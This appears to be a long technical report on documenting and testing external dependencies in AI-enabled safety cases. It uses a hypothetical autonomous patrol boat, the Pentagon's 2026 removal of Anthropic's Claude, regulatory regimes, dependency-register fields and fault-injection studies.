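A service credit can give the supplier a reason to measure and prevent outages, and the outage figures are useful evidence. But the hazard log should list only controls that act before someone gets hurt.

### How the Pentagon lost a supplier

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 while its own staff were using Claude every day. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how this happened, mostly from undisputed facts.

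American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions.

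On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a status that lets the department exclude a company from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using emergency production powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others that already relied on them. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

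Some civilian agencies had almost no time to prepare when the president ordered them to stop using Claude. The federal personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Health department employees had to start mapping what relied on Claude three days after the order, when the department told them on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

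### The two sides' reasons

The department argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. He also objected to a suggestion that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Writing for an advocacy group that supports the department's position, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a vital product makes operations less certain.

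Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The company presented its limits as a judgement about how its models fail, not about how to run military operations, though it also said that removing those limits would betray its founding purpose. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

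The evidence before the California court did not support the fear of remote interference. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the department's systems, it could not view, alter or shut down that copy, or see the department's queries. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud suppliers tested each version before approving it.

The department's concern is stronger for future versions. A customer that wants better models has to keep accepting new ones from the same company, and tests may not reveal every restriction introduced in training. A reviewer should therefore consider separately whether the supplier can change the copy in use and whether the customer can manage without the next version. The patrol boat's owner has less protection against changes to the copy in use than the Pentagon had, because the supplier runs the boat's language model.

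### The work of replacing Claude

Early estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied with what people counted as replacement. A source close to the defence software company Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that exchanging one model for another was simple. Security approval and rebuilding everything around the model would take longer. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes one contractor who expected recertification to take months. The chief executive of another contractor said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

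Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Anthropic's model and rebuild parts of the software, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. Military Times reports that some staff elsewhere went back to searching large datasets by hand with Excel, which is a slow fallback.

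Users also have to learn a new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American she worried that people would rely too heavily on the replacement at first. They would check for Claude's familiar mistakes while the new model made different ones. The patrol boat's operators would have the same problem, so the substitution time should include the time needed to retrain them.

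On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still used Claude the week before, including in military operations, and that it was embedded in Maven (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's.

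By the department's account, the change took a little over seven months, which is longer than the six-month deadline but shorter than the most pessimistic estimate. That time does not reflect the technical work alone. Some users delayed, hoping the dispute would end, and the United States went to war with Iran the day after the president's order. A smaller organisation could move faster because it has fewer systems, or more slowly because suppliers give it less attention.

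Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. Vincent reports that the department now wants several.

### What the courts decided

On 27 August the California court ruled mainly for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the designation did not meet the requirements of the law it was based on. Under the ruling, the department could still choose another supplier and end its contracts lawfully.

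The department had also designated Anthropic under a different law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two to one on 25 September. The majority found that officials reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks they considered necessary. The company's good intentions did not matter, because the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

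On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

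The reach of the ban was also unclear to other companies. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary, reports that government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. CNA reports that, in the meantime, lawyers expected large contractors to remove Claude even though the ban might fail in court. If the patrol boat's builder also sold to a navy, it might drop a supplier over a similar ban, and the boat's owner would lose the service without being party to the dispute.

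### Export limits, escrow and exit plans

A supplier can also become unavailable because its government restricts exports. An export licence for the first version of a model may not cover an upgrade, a repair or the data that engineers need to retrain it. The owner should ask which country's rules apply to each of these. Paragraph 204 of JSP 936 recommends this check so that the ministry stays free to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate what it has bought.

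CSIS proposes several contract terms in case a supplier fails or leaves. One is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds the model weights, training data and configuration files and releases them to the customer under agreed conditions. Others are step-in rights, which let the customer take over running the service, and a successor that both sides name in advance. Suppliers would also have to provide tools for moving to another service and disclose which base models they use and the countries where they run them.

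Escrow works best for a specialised model that the owner could run. If a small company had built and hosted the patrol boat's vision model, a deposited copy could keep the boat working after the company closed. The deposit has to include everything needed to run the model, and the owner should ask someone to test this by starting the model from the deposited files alone. A leading AI company is unlikely to deposit its best model for one harbour customer, and the owner might not have the computers to run it.

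An open-weight language model would give the owner more control, because the supplier could not retire a copy running on the owner's computers or change it without notice. But the owner would have to find faults, apply security fixes and replace hardware itself, and would need staff who could do this for as long as the boat is in service.

For a hosted model, the owner depends mainly on an exit plan, which financial regulators already expect banks to have for important outsourced services. The boat's plan should name a second model and include its results on the 200 radio messages. It should also list the software changes, the operator training and the people who will read messages until the second model is in use. The owner needs to retest the second model whenever either model or the boat's software changes, since old results may no longer apply. If this preparation cuts the substitution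 time from 98 days to 30, the owner would have 30 days to spare when a supplier gives 60 days' notice. If the supplier stopped without notice, people would still have to cover 720 hours of radio.

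## Writing dependencies into the record

By now the patrol boat's owner knows which outside services the boat relies on, how each can fail and which ones are critical. Much of this knowledge is in workshop notes, test files and emails, where a reviewer can't easily check it and a new engineer may never find it. The owner therefore records it in the dependency register, and the safety case cites the register wherever its argument relies on an outside service.

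Several industries already have rules about recording dependencies, but none covers everything the boat's owner needs, because each set of rules was written for a particular unit and purpose.

### What five regimes require

JSP 936, the UK defence directive, deals mainly with models. Paragraph 165 requires a model for real use to come with information "to permit their risk informed use, re-use and further development". The Ministry of Defence adds that this "should include any assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses". Since "should" marks a recommendation, a supplier could leave out the dependencies and argue that it had met the compulsory part. When someone reuses or retrains a model, paragraph 166 puts a matching duty on the risk owner.

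A model's dependencies are only some of the system's dependencies. The developer of the boat's vision model might list a type of camera and a software library, but would have no reason to list the harbour's mobile masts. Other paragraphs partly address this omission by requiring teams to analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including failures in its data, and to account for any differences between the test environment and the final system.

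The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to write technical documentation for each system. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including how the system interacts with hardware or software "that are not part of the AI system itself", "any requirements related to version updates", and any use of "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". On the boat, these items would cover the connection to the language model and the version in use. But they describe a working connection, and Annex IV has no separate item for what happens when it fails. A provider would have to explain that under risk management or "foreseeable unintended outcomes".

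According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July 2026 postponed the duties to these dates. A listed system already on the market by December 2027 must comply only if it is substantially modified afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified.

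The same amendments narrow the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. AI whose failure would endanger people still counts. An owner who has written failure cases will find it easier to tell whether a system still counts. More companies, including some with up to 749 employees, can also use a simplified form of the technical documentation. This form may leave less room for dependencies, which is a good reason to keep the register as a separate document.

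UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, sets criteria for judging a whole safety case. According to UL, it requires a hazard log but does not prescribe a design process. The standard covers power cuts at traffic signals and "incorrect, incomplete, or misleading data provided by sensors", according to an extract on GlobalSpec. A company whose vehicle needs more orderly conditions has to state that limit in its safety case. The third edition came out in 2023, more than two years before dark traffic signals stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

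UL 4600 also lists prompts, which are topics for the design team to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and expects teams to add to them, so a team could cover every prompt and still miss a dependency peculiar to one vehicle. The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the text, explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. An assessor could therefore confirm that every dependency has an entry without judging whether its fallback would work.

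Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a "register of information" on their contracts for outside technology services. The standard templates record which business function each service supports, the subcontractors behind important services, how hard a supplier would be to replace and whether an exit plan exists. Of the five regimes, this one comes closest to a dependency register, but its fields cover contracts and continuity, with no obvious place to record a service that stays available but gives wrong answers.

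Shelby explains that the AI Act's rules for trustworthy AI address whether a system is fit to be relied on, while DORA's rules for resilience address whether the service continues when the system is not.

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials. In its guidance, the agency also asks for each component's level of support and the date that support ends. Because the list is meant for cybersecurity, it describes software in the device and may reveal little about a model that another company hosts.

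| Regime | Unit | Main purpose | What the patrol boat's owner would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, paragraphs 165 and 166 | Model | Informed use and reuse | Dependencies of the whole boat |
| EU AI Act | AI system | Product safety and people's rights | What happens when a connection fails |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicle | A sound safety case | Prompts suited to a harbour |
| DORA | Contracted service | Continuity of financial services | Failure cases for wrong answers |
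| US medical device law | Device | Cybersecurity | Hosted services |

The unit a record describes largely determines what its author leaves out. A complete document about the language model and another about the route planner could both omit that the two may run in the same cloud region. Shelby suggests that firms map their dependencies once and use the result for every regime that applies to them. An owner who does this should build the register around the system's function and extract what each regulator wants.

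### The Turing Institute's system card

A system card can bring some of this information together. Powell and Oswald (2024), of the Alan Turing Institute, designed one in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* for agencies that buy AI from outside suppliers. They based the design on published research, interviews with 28 people and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Ideally, the supplier and the agency complete the card together.

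In the summary, the agency describes how "load bearing" the AI system is across the organisation. This is useful because reliance can spread without anyone deciding it should. A translation tool bought for one team may end up supporting five. However, the field only covers how much the organisation relies on the AI system, and the patrol boat's owner also needs to know how much the system relies on others. Powell and Oswald connect these two kinds of reliance when they warn that an unstable supply of hardware or computing power is a particular risk for load-bearing systems.

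The supply-chain part lists which organisation handled each stage of the system's life, with a contact at each organisation. It then records where the data, hardware, computing power, models and complete system came from. Supporting evidence can include reports from site visits, suppliers' answers to questionnaires, and an assessment of whether a supplier's other customers raise security concerns. If a supplier refuses to provide information, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

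Most of these fields describe how the system was developed. The compute field also covers "how ongoing compute requirements will be met", but no field covers what the system does if it loses computing power during use. The data field concerns training data, so the boat's live traffic feed has no natural place on the card, and neither does a hold-over time or a fallback. The closest substitutes are the plans for monitoring the system and limiting harm that the agency has foreseen.

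These omissions make sense for a document meant to help an agency decide whether to deploy a supplier's system. Powell and Oswald call the template a starting point and recommend trials on real uses. They also treat the completed card as the assurance case itself, which is harder to defend because a card arranges evidence under headings but mostly does not show which claim each item supports. The boat's owner would therefore still need a safety case.

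### The UK Defence AI Centre's handbook

In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre published its *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which offers practical help with JSP 936. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's article on the handbook, reports that it contains templates for short model cards covering a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. The handbook adds system cards because model cards alone do not show enough of the surrounding system. Each is meant to be a "single source of truth" for the system's risks and environment.

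This arrangement suits dependencies better than a model card would. The language model's card could report how often it misreads messages, while the boat's system card could explain that an operator has to catch those errors. Whittaker's article describes the system card's aim but not its fields, so a supplier should ask the ministry where to record outside services.

### An audit requirement that nobody has tested

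Research on auditing AI has also neglected outside services. In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues based 43 requirements for robustness audits on 74 papers chosen from 2,890 search records. They favoured papers that mentioned practitioners and used interviews or surveys, so they may have missed engineering work on dependencies.

They then invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. Of the 143 who replied, 128 gave usable responses. These respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support.

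Two respondents raised a concern about external components that the list did not cover. The researchers rechecked the 74 papers, found support in six of them and added a requirement, MR-8.4, after the survey had closed. Under MR-8.4, auditors should identify the external models, data, software, services and infrastructure that a system depends on, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusion.

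The practitioner support for MR-8.4 therefore consists of two comments. A rating might have added little, since this group endorsed nearly every requirement it saw. A better test would be whether auditors using MR-8.4 find dependencies that auditors without it miss. The researchers have not yet tried any of the 44 requirements in real audits.

The part about limited access is still worth adopting. If the language model's supplier will not name its cloud region, the safety case cannot include the claim that the model and the route planner fail independently. The register should record that the answer is missing, and the argument should not include any conclusion that depends on it.

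### The fields of a register entry

An entry needs enough detail for a reviewer to trace a failure from the supplier to the possible harm, and then to whatever prevents that harm. Eleven fields are usually enough.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Function served | The task that would stop or go wrong without the dependency |
| Supplier chain | The supplier, the companies behind it and where the tracing stopped |
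| Version | What the engineers tested |
| Failure cases | Each way the dependency can fail, including wrong answers |
| Linked hazards | The matching entries in the hazard log |
| Hold-over time | How long the system stays within safe limits in each failure case |
| Fallback | What happens next, who does it and how long it takes |
| Support end date | When support ends, or how much notice the supplier must give |
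| Evidence | Dated results and where to find them |
| Owner | The person who keeps the entry true, and a deputy |
| Review trigger | Events that reopen the entry, and a latest date for review |

Each failure case needs its own entries for hold-over time and fallback. For satellite positioning, a hold-over time of 220 seconds would be correct for a lost signal but dangerously misleading for a false position, which the boat has to detect before it is 11.5 metres off course.

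Some fields will not apply to every dependency. For example, the owner cannot choose a version of the satellite signal, although the receiver's software has one. In such cases the engineers should write "not applicable" and the reason instead of leaving the field blank.

### A strong entry and a weak one

Both entries below use invented details to describe the boat's language model. They assume that the port announces a diving closure at least five minutes before anyone enters the water.

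| Field | Strong entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Function served | Turns port radio messages into route limits that keep the boat out of closed basins | AI services |
| Supplier chain | Bought from the model's maker. Cloud region withheld when asked on 2 October 2026, so assumed to be the route planner's region | A major AI company |
| Version | Dated version accepted on 5 October 2026 | Latest |
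| Failure cases | A: no answer, late answer or refusal. B: missed closure. C: false closure. D: withdrawal | Outage |
| Linked hazards | A, B and D: hazard 7, boat in a basin with divers. C: none, some water goes unpatrolled | None, the boat fails safe |
| Hold-over time | A and D: no fixed limit while the boat stays out of the basins. B: 5 minutes from the announcement | Adequate |
| Fallback | A: boat stays out until an operator reads the message. B: operator compares every message with the model's answer and orders the boat out, 3.5 minutes in the slowest drill. C: operator confirms with the port. D: operators read messages until the second model is ready, about 30 days | Human oversight |
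| Support end date | None announced; 60 days' notice under the contract | Ongoing |
| Evidence | 196 of 200 test messages correct, including all 50 closures; results of 20 operator drills | Supplier's security certificate |
| Owner | Operations manager, by name, with a named deputy | Engineering |
| Review trigger | Supplier notice, new version, significant fall in test results, change to the port's procedure or the operators' rota; otherwise every six months | Annual |

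A reviewer can tell the weak entry from the strong one by asking what would prove each statement wrong. "Latest" remains true however the supplier changes the model, and nobody can show that "adequate" is false. The strong entry gives dates, times and test results that the reviewer can check against the original files.

The reviewer can then follow one failure case from start to finish. If the model misses a closure, the boat has five minutes to leave the basin, and the slowest drill took three and a half, which leaves a margin of 90 seconds. The weak entry gives neither time, so the reviewer cannot make the comparison. It also omits the missed closure, because its author considered only outages.

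Next, the reviewer should look up hazard 7 in the hazard log. If the log still lists only the original check on new route limits, the two documents conflict and the owner has to find out which one describes the boat.

"Human oversight" needs particular attention because it is easy to write in a record. Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control", and calls it fictional if the people or skills it depends on are gone. A reviewer could ask for last month's rota and check whether the operator on a busy night was also supervising other boats.

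The length of an entry is a poor guide to its quality. The entry "cloud region withheld" is useful because it changes how the owner plans for an outage, while several pages pasted from a supplier's brochure could still be a weak entry. A detailed entry can also be false. Reviewers rarely have time to check everything, but they could trace one fact from each critical entry back to its source.

### How an entry enters the safety argument

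A register entry can appear in the argument as a stated assumption, a claim with evidence, or a contract between two parts of the safety case.

An assumption is a statement accepted as true in the argument without proof. For the boat, one assumption would be that the port announces diving closures at least five minutes in advance. The owner does not control the port's procedure and may have no better evidence than a letter from the harbour master. Stating the assumption still helps, because the reviewer can challenge it and the owner knows what to watch.

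A claim needs evidence and should say no more than that evidence supports. Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the language model catches every closure because it caught all 50 in the test. If the true miss rate were 5.8%, the model would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 50. So the test supports only the claim that the model misses fewer than about 6% of closures, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the port closes basins 100 times a year, a miss rate near that limit would mean about six missed closures a year.

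The safety case therefore also depends on the operator. In 20 drills, operators noticed the model's mistake in time every time, but by the same calculation their failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Multiplying the two limits gives about 0.8%, so the model and the operator could both miss up to about one closure in 120. The danger to divers is smaller, because the boat would not be in the affected basin every time. But the multiplication assumes that the two fail independently, and a crackly message could mislead both. Even a well-written entry may support only a modest claim, and the owner might decide to run more drills or keep the boat out of the basins on diving days.

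A contract is useful when different teams write different parts, or modules, of a safety case. Each module guarantees something to the other and states the conditions under which that guarantee holds. In this example, one module covers positioning and the other covers how the boat leaves a narrow channel.

| Module | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | Raises an alarm before the boat is 11.5 metres off course | The error grows by no more than 0.1 metres a second |
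| Leaving the channel | Gets the boat out within 135 seconds of the alarm | An operator decides within 15 seconds |

Together, these promises keep the boat just within its 25-metre limit. Suppose the owner then gives each operator more boats to supervise, so each decision takes 30 seconds. Leaving the channel now takes 150 seconds, and the error reaches 26.5 metres. Neither team has changed its software, but the contract shows that a condition has failed and which promise depends on it.

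Without a contract, two modules can each be sound but not fit together. Powell and Oswald quote a warning from other researchers that "Statistical guarantees may not hold when systems are composed together". For instance, a supplier might have tested the model on clear typed messages, while the boat sends it rough transcripts of radio speech. The contract should therefore state what kind of input each promise covers.

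A contract in the safety case differs from a commercial one. The language model's supplier will probably never sign a promise about diving closures, so someone on the owner's side has to make that promise based on tests, with the operator's check as one of its conditions.

### Why an unmonitored assumption is the weakest form

Any of these forms can become false after a reviewer approves the safety case, but people are more likely to notice with some than with others. Test results have a date and a version, so a reviewer can see when they no longer match the model in service. A contract gives each team a reason to object when the other changes something. An assumption has neither protection, so if the port cuts its notice from five minutes to two, the safety case stays the same even though an operator who takes three and a half minutes would now be too late.

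Waymo relied on an assumption of this kind when it kept its small-fleet rule for dark signals as the fleet grew.

Monitoring an assumption can take little work. The boat's software could record when each closure message arrives and when the closure begins, then alert the owner if the gap is less than five minutes. This might not protect the first divers affected, but it would stop the mistake from continuing for months. Lee and colleagues propose similar monitoring for whole safety cases, with claims linked to live measurements. JSP 936 also requires teams to monitor the operating environment and the AI's performance at a suitable rate.

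Some assumptions, such as the speed of radio signals, hardly need monitoring. When an assumption is too difficult to monitor, such as that a supplier won't soon withdraw a service, the owner can name someone to confirm it by a set date and require the boat to stay out of the basins if no answer comes by then.

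## Testing fallbacks and keeping the record current

The strong register entry for the patrol boat's language model cites 20 operator drills. Without these drills, the owner could only hope that somebody ashore would notice a missed closure in time. Other fallbacks need similar evidence, which engineers usually get by causing the failure on purpose (fault injection). *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between AI programs, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

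A fallback test has to match the failure, because a fallback that works when a service stops may never start when the service returns wrong results.

| Test on the patrol boat | What a pass establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect both links | The boat notices, leaves the fairway and holds its position | Slow links, and losing satellite positioning at the same time |
| Delay or corrupt the traffic feed in simulation | The route planner copes with the faults the engineers chose | Faults nobody thought of, and timing on the boat's own computers |
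| Join an authorised interference trial | The receiver and its alarms respond correctly to real interference | The boat's own harbour and traffic |
| Switch to the second language model | The software and the operators can work with it | Whether its supplier could cope if many customers switched at once |
| Read radio messages by hand | The people on duty can do the job for as long as the exercise lasts | Other shifts, and weeks of the same work |

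### Disconnecting a link

Engineers should test first at the dock, then under way with a safety boat alongside. They record when the boat being tested detects the loss, leaves the fairway and begins holding position, and compare these times with those in the register. One test on a calm afternoon is little evidence of how the boat will perform in a strong tide, so they should also test on at least one day with difficult conditions.

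Where they cut the link also matters. If they unplug the modem on the boat, the boat's software gets an error at once. If they switch off the shore site instead, the modem may still report a good signal while no messages arrive, which is closer to a real power cut. Another test should block only one direction, so that commands reach the boat but video does not return.

### Corrupting data in simulation

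Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous fault thousands of times. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) analysed 18,356 simulated runs in which a self-driving car crossed a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, they altered the information about other traffic that reached the car's controls, for example by hiding a vehicle, inventing one or delaying all the data. The odds of a collision were about three times as high with a fault as without one, and about five times as high when a vehicle was hidden.

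The effect on collisions depended heavily on the size and direction of the fault. A delay of 20 simulation cycles had no statistically significant effect, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the car's picture 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while the same error to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the cross traffic. An owner who tested only the short delay or the leftward error could have concluded that the fault was harmless. The study used a single junction, so its figures won't apply to a harbour, but engineers there can use the same approach and vary each fault until the system fails.

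*JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to the patrol boat's problem. The researchers built a simulator from ship traffic recorded in the Singapore Strait and trained a program to steer large ships through it. A separate safety layer predicted where nearby ships would go and changed the steered ship's course if a collision looked likely. The researchers then made the position data for the nearby ships outdated or inaccurate. The table shows the share of 7,600 voyages in one anchorage area that ended in a collision.

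| Positions of nearby ships | Without the safety layer | With the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| 30 seconds old | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Random errors of about 10 metres | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| Random errors of about 25 metres | 19.4% | 26.1% |

Old position data did limited harm, so a team that tested only delays would have passed the safety layer. But small random errors in position made the layer nearly useless, and larger ones made it worse than having none. The layer calculates a ship's speed from its last two positions, ten seconds apart, and projects that speed up to 160 seconds ahead. Errors of 10 metres in each position typically put the speed off by about 1.4 metres a second. By the end of the projection, the predicted position is off by more than 200 metres, and the layer steers away from places where no ship is going.

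The result for old data may understate the risk in a harbour with ferries, because most of the nearby ships were at anchor. In a more crowded anchorage, position data that was 30 seconds old raised the collision rate from 3.6% to 5.4%.

Software simulation can also miss problems that appear only on the real computer. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect that computer to a simulated world. Yuan and Kurdahi (*FaultGene*, 2026) tested a self-driving system this way and discarded some of its camera frames. With 1% of frames missing, the car completed 97% of its overtaking runs, but with 10% missing it completed only 55%. It still completed 94% of the runs in which it followed another vehicle, so testing only the easiest manoeuvre would have missed most of the problem. Yuan and Kurdahi also had a language model write fault tests automatically. The lowest overtaking completion rate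 in those tests was 62%, so generated tests may be too optimistic in the hardest cases.

### Faults in a hosted AI service

Engineers can test a hosted model by placing a small program between it and the boat's software to change the model's replies. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes time-outs, request limits, cut-off replies, changed formats, stale data and empty results. Empty replies need particular attention on the patrol boat because the software might read one as "no route limit".

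An AI program may not notice bad data by itself. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this in 1,920 trials with six language models that used software tools to complete tasks. The models treated a tool's result as a problem in 91% of cases when the tool returned an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of cases when nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck. Telling the models to check each result made no measurable difference.

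Kraishan also ran the same tasks without faults and found that two such runs ended in the same state only 63% of the time. Engineers testing an AI system therefore need repeated runs without the fault, or they may blame the fault for ordinary variation.

### An organised interference trial

The patrol boat's owner can't test the boat against satellite interference by switching on a jammer in the harbour. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) notes that the law forbids such transmissions, which leaves engineers short of field data.

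Norwegian authorities offer a legal alternative called Jammertest, a week of deliberate interference each September on the island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the signals. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers, describes four test areas: one for powerful transmitters, one for small jammers, one for moving vehicles and one at an airport. A public catalogue describes each test in advance. Afterwards, participants get a log of what the organisers transmitted and when, which they can compare with their receivers' behaviour. They can return the next year to check whether a repair worked.

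The European Space Agency's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025) reports that the 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, with equipment on vessels, vehicles and aircraft. The head of the event says the aim is to knock out every receiver at some point.

The trials have exposed weaknesses in alarms and backups as well as in receivers. In *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), the accuracy of one receiver's warnings fell to 50% during some of the jamming because it wrongly reported spoofing. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that the 2024 event also disrupted both the timing of mobile phone masts and the databases that phones use to estimate their location. A boat that used the mobile network as its backup could therefore lose satellite and mobile positioning at the same time.

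If a supplier states that it "took part in Jammertest", the reviewer should ask for its results alongside the official log, and for details of the set-up, because the statement doesn't show how the product performed and the organisers do not collect participants' weaknesses. Kongsberg's *Jammertest 2026*, for example, describes using a car to test reference equipment for ships' dynamic positioning. Such a test can show how the equipment responds to interference, but not how a ship would move when its thrusters act on a false position.

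An owner who cannot travel to Norway can test against recordings in a laboratory. ESA offers this service, and its *Testnor GNSS Interference Service* describes a two-year project that began in September 2026 to make more recordings at Jammertest.

### Switching models and working by hand

The second language model should handle live radio messages for at least a full shift, since the 200 recorded messages may not include this month's ship names or a new operator's accent. The first model can keep running in the background for comparison. Engineers should also practise switching back to the first model.

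During the manual exercise, the control-room software hides the model's answers, and the operator reads each message and sets the route limits. If the supplier withdrew without notice, people would have to do this around the clock for about 30 days, even with a prepared exit plan. That is 90 eight-hour shifts, and a two-hour exercise does not test whether the owner could staff them. A manager can check this by writing a rota with real names, including nights and holidays.

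### Several failures at once, and a whole fleet

Most tests introduce one fault at a time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a free toolkit for damaging camera, laser and radar data, but applies at most one fault to each frame. Combinations of faults can matter. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a simulated vehicle went from safe to faulty behaviour when one sensor signal arrived late and another was stuck at a fixed value.

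Nobody can test every combination of failures, because a boat with 12 failure cases has 66 possible pairs and 220 groups of three. Engineers should start with failures that share a cause. For example, interference could take away the boat's position, clock and dynamic positioning together, while a cloud failure could stop the route planner, the language model and the login service.

Fleet failures need a different test, because one boat cannot create a queue of requests. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout. The patrol boat's owner could keep the boats at the dock, send the operators simulated requests from all of them at once, and compare the time taken to answer the last request with what the register records. This exercise would not test what happens on the water, where boats that stop together may block one another or a ferry.

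### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby's rule that a written fallback is not a control unless it has resources applies especially to people. The firm must staff a human fallback, make sure those people can still do the work without the AI, and exercise the fallback often enough to keep it usable.

On the patrol boat, an outage of the language model is not critical as long as an operator can read the messages instead. If the owner cuts the night shift, or if the operators no longer recognise the port's radio phrases, the same outage could end the patrols.

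Shelby offers no data on how quickly people lose such skills, but studies in medicine and aviation give some evidence. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. This is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study compared different patients at different times, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

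In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If boat operators are similar, they may still steer well by video after months of automation but get worse at working out which basin a message refers to. Exercises should therefore test judgement as well as steering.

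Neither study shows how often an owner should hold drills. The owner can find out by recording how long each drill takes and the mistakes made in it, then holding drills more often if the results get worse.

### Choosing a sign, a limit and an action

Between exercises, the owner needs to know whether the assumptions in the record still hold. To monitor an assumption, engineers choose something measurable, set a limit and decide in advance what happens when the measurement crosses it.

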